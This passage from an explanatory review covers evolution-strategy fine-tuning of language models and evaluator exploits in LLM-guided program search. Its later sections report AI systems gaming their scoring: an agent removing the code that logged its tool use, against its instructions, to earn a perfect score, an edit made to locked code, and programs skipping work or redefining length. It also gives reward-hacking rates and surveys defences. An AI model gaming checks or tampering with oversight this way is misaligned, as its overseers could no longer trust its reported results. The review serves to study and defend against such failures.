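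Suppose the current model scores 60 and three copies score 50, 52 and 54. Subtracting the copies' average of 52 leaves −2, 0 and 2, so the update moves towards the third copy's noise and away from the first's, even though all three copies score below the current model.

The copies are worse because any large random change damages a trained model. But with billions of parameters, the lengths of the noise vectors typically differ by only about 0.001%. If the damage depends mainly on length, it is nearly the same for every copy, and subtracting the average score removes it. The remaining differences in score show which directions are better.

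The update is also much shorter than the perturbations, about one eleventh as long with the settings that Dailey and colleagues used. If damage grows with the square of the distance, the update causes about 1/120 as much damage as a perturbation, yet on average it moves the weights by half of σ along the true gradient.

Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but significantly less than with the weighted average. On an ideal linear slope, the best of 30 perturbations has a component of about 2σ along the gradient, which shrinks to about 0.19σ after scaling. The weighted average has a component of 0.5σ from the same 30 scores.

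With smaller perturbations, more copies beat the current model, but training was slower because noise obscured the differences between their scores. The quality of the best candidate is therefore a poor guide to whether this kind of search is working.

### Training for short answers

Qiu and colleagues also claimed that evolution strategies are less prone to evaluator exploits than reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer briefly. For each question they had a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color". If y is the model's answer and s is that shortest answer, the score was

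$$R = -|\text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s)|$$

where len counts characters. The best possible score is 0, and "Red" gets it, but so does "Dog" or any three symbols. The score is clearly misspecified, since it ignores whether the answer is right.

They ran each setting four times, for 1,000 updates. The rewards below must be on a rescaled version of the score, because the formula never gives a positive number:

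| Method | Weight of KL penalty | Average reward | KL divergence from original model | Exploit seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | no |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | no |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | no |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | no |

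With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. The evolution strategy never did, though nothing in its score discouraged it. It can't have avoided the exploit merely by optimising less, because its rewards were as high as GRPO's. (The averages leave out the runs with exploits, so the first two rows make GRPO look better behaved than it was.)

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that GRPO picks each token partly at random, so it can produce an odd symbol that scores well and then reinforce it. The second is that an evolution strategy smooths the score over a region of weights, so an exploit that works only in a narrow range of weights adds little to the smoothed score.

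The second argument is limited because smoothing removes only fragile exploits, not all unwanted ones. If a reward model overrates long answers, many settings of the weights will produce long answers, and small random changes to the weights won't stop them. An evolution strategy would presumably exploit that error as readily as GRPO.

The experiment is also small. If the true chance of an exploit were 30% per run, all eight runs would still be clean about 6% of the time. All eight used the same model and evaluator, and GRPO also avoided the exploit once its penalty was large enough. Qiu and colleagues checked for side effects with another proxy, using KL divergence to judge whether the model had kept its abilities. They had found that KL divergence correlates strongly with question-answering performance, but a model that answered "Dog" in place of "Red" could be harder to detect this way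 than one that printed symbols.

The experiment shows that the two methods can respond differently to the same flawed score, but it only weakly supports the general claim that evolution strategies resist exploits. A much better test would use several flawed evaluators of different kinds, increase the selection pressure step by step, and measure the intended objective separately, as the gold-model experiment did for best-of-n.

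### EGGROLL and rank-one perturbations

The plain method is slow with large populations. A graphics processor is fast when it reads a weight once and uses it in many calculations, but each perturbed copy has its own weights to read. Qiu and colleagues got round this by testing few copies on many questions each. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, changed the perturbations instead. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for an m × n weight matrix W from two thin matrices, A with r columns and B with r columns:

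$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}AB^T$$

This needs (m + n)r random numbers instead of mn. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 1, that is 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. The copies can also share most of the calculation. For an input x,

$$(W+\sigma E)x = Wx + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}A(B^Tx)$$

so every copy uses the same W and adds a cheap correction of its own. Sarkar and colleagues report training a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations, at up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

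A large population can change a matrix in any way, even though each noise matrix is restricted. With r = 1, A and B are single columns, say (1, −2) and (0.5, 1). The noise matrix then has rows (0.5, 1) and (−1, −2), and the second row is −2 times the first. Almost no matrices have this form, but the update is a weighted sum of many that do, and a sum of N of them can have up to N independent rows.

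Each rank-one perturbation is also nearly as informative as an ordinary one. An entry of the noise matrix is a product $a_ib_j$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Two different entries are uncorrelated, even in the same row, because $a_1b_1 \times a_1b_2$ averages to zero when $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent. If the score changes linearly with the weights, these properties are enough to make the average estimate equal the true gradient.

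Low-rank perturbations increase the variance. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that an ordinary perturbation of an m × n matrix gives a variance proportional to mn + 1, and that using rank r adds 2(m + n + 1)/r. For a 16 × 16 block with r = 1, the increase is 26%, which matched their measurements. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with the same rank, it is 0.098%.

Low-rank perturbations can mislead the search when the score curves sharply within the distance of a perturbation. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a landscape on which rank-one EGGROLL moves away from a true peak while rank two moves towards it. They found no sign of this in real models, where the estimated direction was about equally accurate at every rank they tried. Rank eight gave no reliable improvement over rank one and took 12 to 25% longer. The size of the perturbations mattered far more than their rank.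 Making them four times larger cut the average reward by 70 to 100%.

EGGROLL tests each perturbation in both directions, like the 2017 method. Kaya and Hashemi's version, LOO-ROLL, also saves computation by testing each perturbation only once and comparing its score with the other copies' average score. In the same training time, about 29 hours, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 44.7% to 52.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of a model of the same size rose from 71.2% to 79.1%.

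With the same number of evaluations, LOO-ROLL halved the error of each update but barely changed accuracy. The gains came from fitting in more updates, an average of 523 compared with 200 in the MATH-500 runs. This agrees with the earlier MNIST results, in which even very inaccurate updates added up to good progress.

### Drift and forgetting

Some of this noise remains in the weights. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO, and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, which measures common-sense sentence completion. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy stopped rising after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy continued to fall and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.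 It had changed most of the weights, while GRPO had left about 95% essentially unchanged. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured forgetting on only one task.

Hoy and colleagues explained where the drift comes from. Most directions in weight space have almost no effect on the score, so the evolution strategy gets no information about them and wanders at random. After T updates with step size α, population N and d parameters, the expected squared distance from the start is

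$$\alpha^2\,\frac{Td}{N}$$

They trained their 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, with α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 updates per task. The formula contains nothing about the tasks, but it predicts the measured distances almost exactly:

| Total updates | Distance predicted | Evolution strategy, measured | GRPO, measured | General knowledge (MMLU), evolution strategy | General knowledge, GRPO |
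|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 | 73.8% | 78.3% |

The model scored 77.5% on MMLU before training. The evolution strategy lowered that score by 3.7 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. A second model lost more accuracy on a task it wasn't being trained on. Its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% when it was trained on the other three tasks with the evolution strategy, but rose slightly with GRPO.

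The two methods' updates were almost at right angles to each other, yet when Hoy and colleagues averaged the weights of the two trained models in various proportions, accuracy did not collapse at any proportion. This makes sense if both methods made similar progress in the few directions that matter for the tasks, and the evolution strategy also took a long random walk in the other directions.

After 100 updates, the typical weight has drifted by α√(T/N), or about 0.0014, slightly less than the noise of 0.0015 in each perturbed copy. The trained model is therefore about as far from the original as one perturbed copy is. After 400 updates it is twice as far, so stopping early is a sensible remedy. In the sequential tests, Hoy and colleagues found clear forgetting with 300 updates per task but much less with 100. A larger population would also help, but halving the drift takes four times as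 many evaluations.

With large drift, a model's behaviour can look well preserved on its training task while changing elsewhere. The evolution strategy's lower KL divergence in the short-answer experiment therefore does not show that it preserved the model's behaviour in general. Hoy and colleagues also measured a lower divergence with the evolution strategy on the first task they trained (0.21 nats, against 0.38 for GRPO), but training on mathematics then shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 nats with the evolution strategy and 0.01 with GRPO.

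Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, attribute forgetting to overfitting on small training sets rather than to drift, since Abdi and colleagues used only 200 examples per task. They found that the larger weight changes alone account for the improvement on the new task, and that other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings. The first finding shows that most of the drift does nothing for the new task, but that drift could still harm old ones. Hoy and colleagues provide some evidence of such harm, because moving the weights in purely random directions damaged other abilities in much the same way. But they also trained on 200 examples per task, so overfitting may have contributed.

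Ba and colleagues also report that the evolution strategy had an advantage over GRPO. GRPO increased the chance of a single answer being right more than the evolution strategy did, but it often made the answers so alike that extra attempts stopped helping. In 15 of 18 comparisons after training on school mathematics, the GRPO model was less likely than the untrained one to get at least one right answer in 16 or 32 attempts. On average, the evolution strategy improved both the chance of a single answer being right and the chance of getting at least one right answer in that many attempts. In Beck and colleagues' circle-packing test, by contrast, it raised the average score but lowered the best.

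### Neural Thickets

If small random changes to a model's weights carry so much information, some of them might be useful without any further training. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding noise with σ = 0.005 to Qwen models of different sizes. They counted how many of 500 perturbed copies did at least as well as the original:

| Task | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 32 billion parameters |
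|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

Good copies are rare around the small model, but so common around the large one that Gan and Isola call the region a thicket. Most of these copies are specialists, so one that improves at mathematics may get worse at chemistry.

This fits the finding that all 30 copies can be worse than the current model. Dailey and colleagues also found many copies that beat the current model early in their runs, but these disappeared as training continued. A pretrained model is a compromise between many tasks, so it is easy to improve on any one of them, but a few hundred updates on that task use up the easy improvements.

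Gan and Isola turned the finding into a method, RandOpt, which is best-of-n sampling applied to weights:

1. Make 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of the model.
2. Score each on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. For each new question, have all 50 answer and return the most common answer.

With the same amount of training computation, the method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It can also be fast, because the copies don't depend on each other and can run in parallel. With 2,000 copies and 200 processors, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes.

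Much of RandOpt's advantage comes from the vote. It does substantially worse when it keeps only one copy, and the PPO and GRPO models in the main comparison gave one answer each. When PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy also used a vote among 50 answers, all three reached about 79% on Countdown with the same 7-billion-parameter model. Running 50 models for every question takes a lot of compute, but Gan and Isola trained a single model to imitate them with little loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 58.8% to 76.4% with the vote, and the single model trained to imitate the 50 scored 74.9%.

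Some of the improvement is also just better formatting, because GSM8K's checker rejects right answers in the wrong format. In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, 19.0 points of the gain came from questions that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong. GRPO's gains were similarly mixed. Choosing copies by their test scores favours any change that raises the score, and the right format is presumably easier to find by chance than a new way of reasoning.

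### What pretraining contributes

This is consistent with the arithmetic about dimensions, which concerns the whole space of weights. If the score depends on only 100 directions, the correlation within those directions is about √(30/130), or 48%. The errors in the other directions add up to the drift, which does little harm to performance on the new task.

Nobody has counted the directions that matter for a typical task. Gan and Isola cite work from 2026 in which changing only 13 parameters taught a model mathematical reasoning, which suggests that the number can be small. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need smaller populations, although one would expect more parameters to require larger ones. *Hyper-ES* (2026), by contrast, argues that the useful part of each update is so small that searching all the weights directly is "ineffective and unstable", and that the search should first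 be restricted to fewer, relevant directions. The accuracy results are hard to reconcile with "ineffective", but the forgetting gives some support to restricting the search.

Pretraining by gradient descent makes the rest of the search easy. It produces a model that can nearly do the task, and small changes to that model's weights lead to different but still sensible behaviour. Gan and Isola reproduced this with a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Pretraining on many kinds of curve produced a thicket, but without pretraining, small perturbations had almost no useful effect. On language models that had not been pretrained, RandOpt's accuracy stayed close to zero at every size.

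Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a language model from scratch. The model used only whole-number arithmetic, which ordinary gradient methods handle badly. Its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a different kind of network trained by gradient descent. But they used up to 1,048,576 perturbations per update, about 35,000 times as many as Qiu and colleagues needed to improve a model that gradient descent had already trained.

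## Evaluator exploits in program search, and the defences

A search over programs can interfere with the scoring because the evaluator has to run each candidate, whereas a search over model weights can only change how a model answers. A candidate program can delete a file, redefine a basic function or skip most of the work, and the search will keep it if the score rises.

### How one false score takes over a search

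An exploit spoils one answer in best-of-n sampling, but it can spoil the rest of the run in an evolutionary search, because the program with the false score becomes a parent. Suppose a database holds 100 programs that each correctly score 70, and a new program scores 96 through a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose also that the search picks parents with probability proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where s is a program's score and T is 5. FunSearch applies this rule to groups of programs. The exploit is then about 180 times as likely to be picked as any one of the other programs. It supplies 64% of the parents at first, and about 90% once there are five copies of it.

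The search needs to find an exploit only once, because a program without one is unlikely to score higher. If one proposal in 1,000 contains an exploit, the chance of finding at least one is about 10% in 100 proposals, 63% in 1,000 and almost 100% in 10,000.

Deleting the winning program afterwards may not help much. In the search that rewarded a schedule containing only three of the 300 transactions, the 69 highest-scoring programs in the worst run all had the same fault.

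### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics processors. A successful candidate program had to produce the same output as the original in less time. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but programmers who reran the published code soon found that one program, supposedly about 150 times faster, was slower than the original. The evaluator had left correct results in memory, where a candidate could reuse them without doing the calculation. Sakana acknowledged the flaw and revised its evaluator.

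Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tried three open-source search systems on ten problems in computer systems. One problem concerned mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The program had to decide how many copies of each expert to make and which graphics processor should hold them. The score combined the program's speed with the load balance, the average load per processor divided by the highest load. One candidate achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues then required at least one copy of every expert.

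Two of their other problems produced more direct cheating. One program deleted the variable that held a memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued without the limit. Another cut the cost of sending data between data centres by 90% because it didn't send all of the data.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a single flaw. A language model stores intermediate results for every token in its prompt, and this cache takes up a lot of memory when the prompt is long. The researchers were searching for a rule that could discard most of the cache with little loss of accuracy. Two evolved programs seemed to do this, each scoring 95.6 on a long-text benchmark with 88% of the cache supposedly discarded, compared with 95.7 for the full cache.

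The scores looked suspicious, so Poudel and colleagues checked the programs' output and found that the programs kept every token. Each program ranked the tokens correctly, but an edit had removed the few characters of code that selected the top-ranked ones. The evaluator did not count how many tokens each program kept. After the researchers restored the code, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best existing rules scored about 70.

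The 27.0 may reflect a second kind of damage. Once a program keeps every token, how it ranks them no longer affects the score. Selection then no longer removes harmful edits to a good ranking formula, so the formula can drift, as the string did in the needle-in-a-haystack search.

In a later run, Poudel and colleagues marked only the ranking formula as editable. At round 1,073 the best program legitimately scored 90.7 with 83% of the cache discarded. The search did not keep this program, and by round 1,264 the best one scored 95.6 because the language model had made the same deletion in the supposedly locked code.

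Evaluators for mathematical problems have loopholes as well. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and observed it exploiting such loopholes, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that evaluators often check a condition at a limited number of points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at every multiple of 0.001. The function −sin²(1000πx) passes because it is zero at all of those points, but it is negative everywhere between them. Another cause was that some evaluators relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

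*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It describes exploits as a frequent failure, although AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function. One mathematician reported that the system had defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. An evaluator checking the length of such a list would get whatever number the candidate's code supplied.

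### An agent that edits itself

The exploits so far affected the program that a search was trying to improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the same kind of search to a coding agent, which is a language model together with the software that lets it read, edit and run code. The language model stayed fixed, but the agent could rewrite the software around it. Each round went as follows:

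1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test results and propose a new feature.
3. Have it add that feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it passes.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. Additions to the agent included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them.

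In a smaller experiment, researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, such as software tests. The evaluator detected real tool use by looking for markers in the agent's records. One agent removed the code that wrote the markers, against its instructions. The evaluator then no longer detected any false claims and gave the agent a perfect score. The researchers discovered this when they examined the agent's code.

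The rule for picking parents limits how fast such an exploit can spread. If an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score and inversely proportional to one plus its number of offspring, an agent with a perfect false score and nine offspring is less likely to be picked than an agent with half the score and none. The search keeps exploring other lines, but the false score remains the highest in the archive. Zhang and colleagues also kept the archive and the selection rule outside the code that agents could edit.

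### What recurs across methods

These failures also occur outside program search. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, involving the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews and publications. The collection mostly excludes tests that researchers staged to see whether a model would misbehave.

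Two kinds of failure recur: a system earns a high score without doing the intended task, or it breaks a constraint that its designers thought would hold. One game-playing system, for instance, sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to look as if it had succeeded. Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models have not removed these failures and can "supercharge" them.

Like the earlier collection by Lehman and colleagues, this one does not report how often exploits occur, so it cannot show that they have become more common with language models. Some of the surprises were successes, such as an unconventional move that helped the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion.

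### How often gains are false

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports rates of reward hacking across thousands of runs by three leading language models in five agent set-ups. The agents repeatedly edited programs to improve their results on a public set of tasks. The researchers then tested the programs on other tasks that the agents could not access. They counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it raised the public score without improving the result on the hidden tasks.

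By this definition, reward hacking occurred in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, where the task is to speed up programs for graphics processors, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of difficult algorithm-design problems. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 search steps to 57.8% after 100.

The definition can also include runs in which no program exploited a flaw. A program tuned to the input sizes in the public tasks may be no faster on other sizes, which is ordinary overfitting. Random variation in running times can also produce false gains. If measured speeds vary by 1% and none of the edits has any effect, the best of 10 versions will look about 1.5% faster on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5% faster. The hidden tasks would show no gain, so these runs could count as reward hacking unless the researchers ignored small improvements. The share of runs counted as reward hacking would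 then rise with the number of steps, even if no candidate had exploited a flaw.

The definition can also miss exploits, because a flaw that affects the public and hidden tasks equally raises both scores. The cache programs that kept every token, for example, would have appeared to make real gains. The percentages could therefore be higher or lower than the true frequency of exploits. They measure how often an apparent improvement failed to carry over to new tasks, which is what a user of the program needs to know.

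The share rose less from 10 to 100 steps than it would have with a constant risk per step. The 26.4% share after 10 steps implies a risk of about 3% per step, which would give 95% after 100 steps. Presumably, some tasks were much easier to exploit or overfit than others, or later edits turned some false gains into real ones.

Oved and colleagues found invalid winners on two of the five tasks in their audit. They counted only definite faults, but five tasks are too few to give a reliable rate.

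### Held-out tests

A held-out evaluation is the most direct defence, and the ICLR study shows how many false gains it can expose. It can also support a claim of real progress. Zhang and colleagues tested their evolved agents on a benchmark that had played no part in the search. The second benchmark here is Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages:

| Agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
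|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Best agent evolved on SWE-bench | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Best agent evolved on Polyglot | 24.5% | 30.7% |

Zhang and colleagues take the gains in both directions as evidence of general skill. The results for the agent evolved on SWE-bench support this, since it did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, so much of the improvement on SWE-bench is probably specific to that benchmark. This need not involve an exploit, because SWE-bench tasks often require edits to several files, while Polyglot tasks mostly involve one.

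A held-out test helps only if it can detect the flaw. The two cache programs both scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, after a search that used a small part of it. The extra questions didn't expose the exploit because the full test didn't count the tokens either. Checking a different property, such as memory use, would have exposed it.

The test must also play no part in selecting candidates. In the cache searches, candidates that did well in a first stage went on to a "held-out" second stage, but the second-stage score made up 75% of the total score used to judge programs, so it was part of the proxy objective. Even a test run only at the end is subject to the optimizer's curse if people use it to choose the winner.

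Diverse tests reduce overfitting but do not remove it. Cheng and colleagues evolved rules for running jobs on cheap cloud computers that may become unavailable at any time. Rules evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on new patterns than rules evolved on several. In the main experiment, they gave the search 30% of the records and reported results on the full set, which included that 30%, so the test was only partly held out.

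### Hidden and protected scoring code

Making the scoring code impossible to edit prevents a candidate from editing its own score, but the candidate can still return something that the evaluator misinterprets, like the list with a false length. The study by Bäuerle and colleagues shows that this protection is not sufficient, since AlphaEvolve's evaluator already had it.

Running the candidate in a separate process prevents some of these tricks, because the candidate then returns plain data, such as a list of numbers in a fixed format, and the evaluator counts the numbers with its own code. A restricted environment, or sandbox, can also block access to answer files and other programs. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in sandboxes with time limits. But neither measure would have stopped the cache programs, which returned valid token numbers but too many of them.

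Designers can also hide the scoring code from the language model, which makes an exploit harder to plan. But a search can still find a flaw, as one did with Sims's falling creatures, because the scores show which candidates do well.

Hiding information from the search can make honest progress slower. Cheng and colleagues tested this on the cloud-computing problem by varying how much detail about the results the language model received:

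| Feedback to the language model | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Total cost only | 7.7% |
| Results for the five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Detailed results for every scenario | 10.2% |

They attribute the weaker result with full detail to overfitting. The test covered only one problem, but it suggests that a moderate amount of feedback can be better than either extreme.

### Restricted edits

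Another defence is to let the language model change only a marked part of the program. Cheng and colleagues report that exploits became more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file. Such rewrites produced both the program that removed its memory limit and the one that failed to send all the data. With smaller edits, the designers could have put the memory limit outside the editable part. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more varied programs.

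The restriction works only if the software enforces it. Poudel and colleagues put markers around the ranking formula and assumed that their search system, OpenEvolve, would reject edits outside them. OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, and its standard prompt did not explain them to the language model. The model changed code outside the markers at least twice during the long search run. Poudel and colleagues proposed about ten lines of code to reject such edits and a sentence in the prompt to explain the rule.

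Enforcement can stop a candidate from tampering with surrounding code, but it cannot correct a bad score. The load-balancing program that ignored 97% of the experts was misusing a decision it was supposed to make. Tighter limits can also exclude good solutions. Cheng and colleagues found that a search starting from several programs with different structures reached a higher score than one in which every part of the population started from the same strong program, so a search that can only adjust one formula may miss a better design.

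### Reviewers and self-critique

People found many of the exploits by looking at the winning program or its output. Reading the program is practical when it is short, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where the average length ranged from 262 to 458 lines, depending on the search system. An AlphaEvolve experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, so the mathematicians mostly looked at pictures and at the mathematical objects the programs produced.

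A second language model can review more programs than people can. The AlphaEvolve interface uses one to check the user's problem description and scoring code for known weaknesses before an experiment starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common exploits, but others emerged during the searches. Their evidence comes from interviews and usage records, with no comparison group without the reviewer, so it does not show how many exploits the reviewer prevented.

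A reviewer used during the search is another evaluator that candidates can exploit. Suppose it recognises 90% of exploits and judges each one independently. If it checks only the final winner, it misses an exploit one time in ten. If it filters every candidate and the search produces 50 different exploits, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one gets through and can then become a parent. Reviewing only the final winner avoids this selection effect, but by then the search may have used its whole budget on copies of an exploit. A sensible compromise is to review the leading program at intervals and restart from an earlier program if the leader fails the review.

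Another defence is retrospection, in which the agent criticises its own work, either at random moments or after a large jump in the public score. In the ICLR study, this reduced reward hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. A reduction of that size from the overall rate of 73.8% would still leave more than half of the optimisations with false gains. On ALE-Bench, retrospection produced no consistent reduction, and in some settings it increased reward hacking.

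The kind of failure may explain part of the difference. An agent that reads its own code can notice a missing calculation, but it can't easily tell whether a sensible-looking algorithm is overfitted to the public tasks.

### Attack and repair

When people find an exploit, they usually repair the evaluator and run the search again. The mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study often ran a short trial, watched for false progress and restarted with a corrected problem before starting a run of several days. One of them said it "takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

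A repair is most useful when it enforces a condition that every valid answer must meet. Poudel and colleagues now require a program that selects individual tokens to return exactly the permitted number of different, valid token positions. This blocks every program that keeps too many tokens, while a rule against the particular deletion they had found would have blocked only one way of keeping too many.

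They also treat a program that breaks these conditions as invalid instead of giving it a low score. Cheng and colleagues recommend more leniency towards failed programs, because these may contain good ideas. In one of their searches, a program that didn't finish within 600 seconds became the best of the run after a repair cut its time to 2.6 seconds. The two policies suit different faults. Being too slow doesn't raise a program's score, so keeping a slow program for repair is fairly safe, but one that scores highly by breaking a rule may still beat programs that follow the rules, even after a small penalty.

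Designers can ask a language model to attack the evaluator, then repair each flaw it finds and repeat until the attacks fail. But even a long series of failed attacks gives limited assurance. If M independent attempts find no exploit, then with 95% confidence the chance that any given attempt finds one is below about 3/M. After 3,000 failed attempts, that chance could still be as high as one in 1,000, and at that rate a search of 10,000 proposals would produce about ten exploits. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any exploit in that search is below 5%, designers would need about 600,000 failed attempts, 60 times the number of proposals.

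This calculation assumes that the search proposes the same kinds of program as the attackers do. A more capable language model may propose different kinds, so designers would have to repeat the attacks whenever they changed models. Better models can also help with the attacks, but the search can still exploit the evaluator if the attackers miss a single important flaw.

Poudel and colleagues expect models with stronger reasoning to be more likely to respect limits that the software does not enforce, though their long run used a weaker model. The other evidence gives little reason to rely on this. AlphaEvolve's users often encountered exploits, and the high rates in the ICLR study came from leading models. Weak models can find exploits too, since taking advantage of the flaw in the cache evaluator required deleting only a few characters.

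Repairs can permanently close a class of loopholes when the evaluator can check a solution completely. Georgiev and colleagues used complete checking for one of their results in geometry. AlphaEvolve proposed a general construction in three dimensions, a second AI system derived and proved a formula for its size, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

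Programs for graphics processors are harder to score completely, because speed is part of the objective. A proof could guarantee that a program's output is always correct, but the evaluator would still have to time the program on particular inputs and hardware, and the search could overfit to those.
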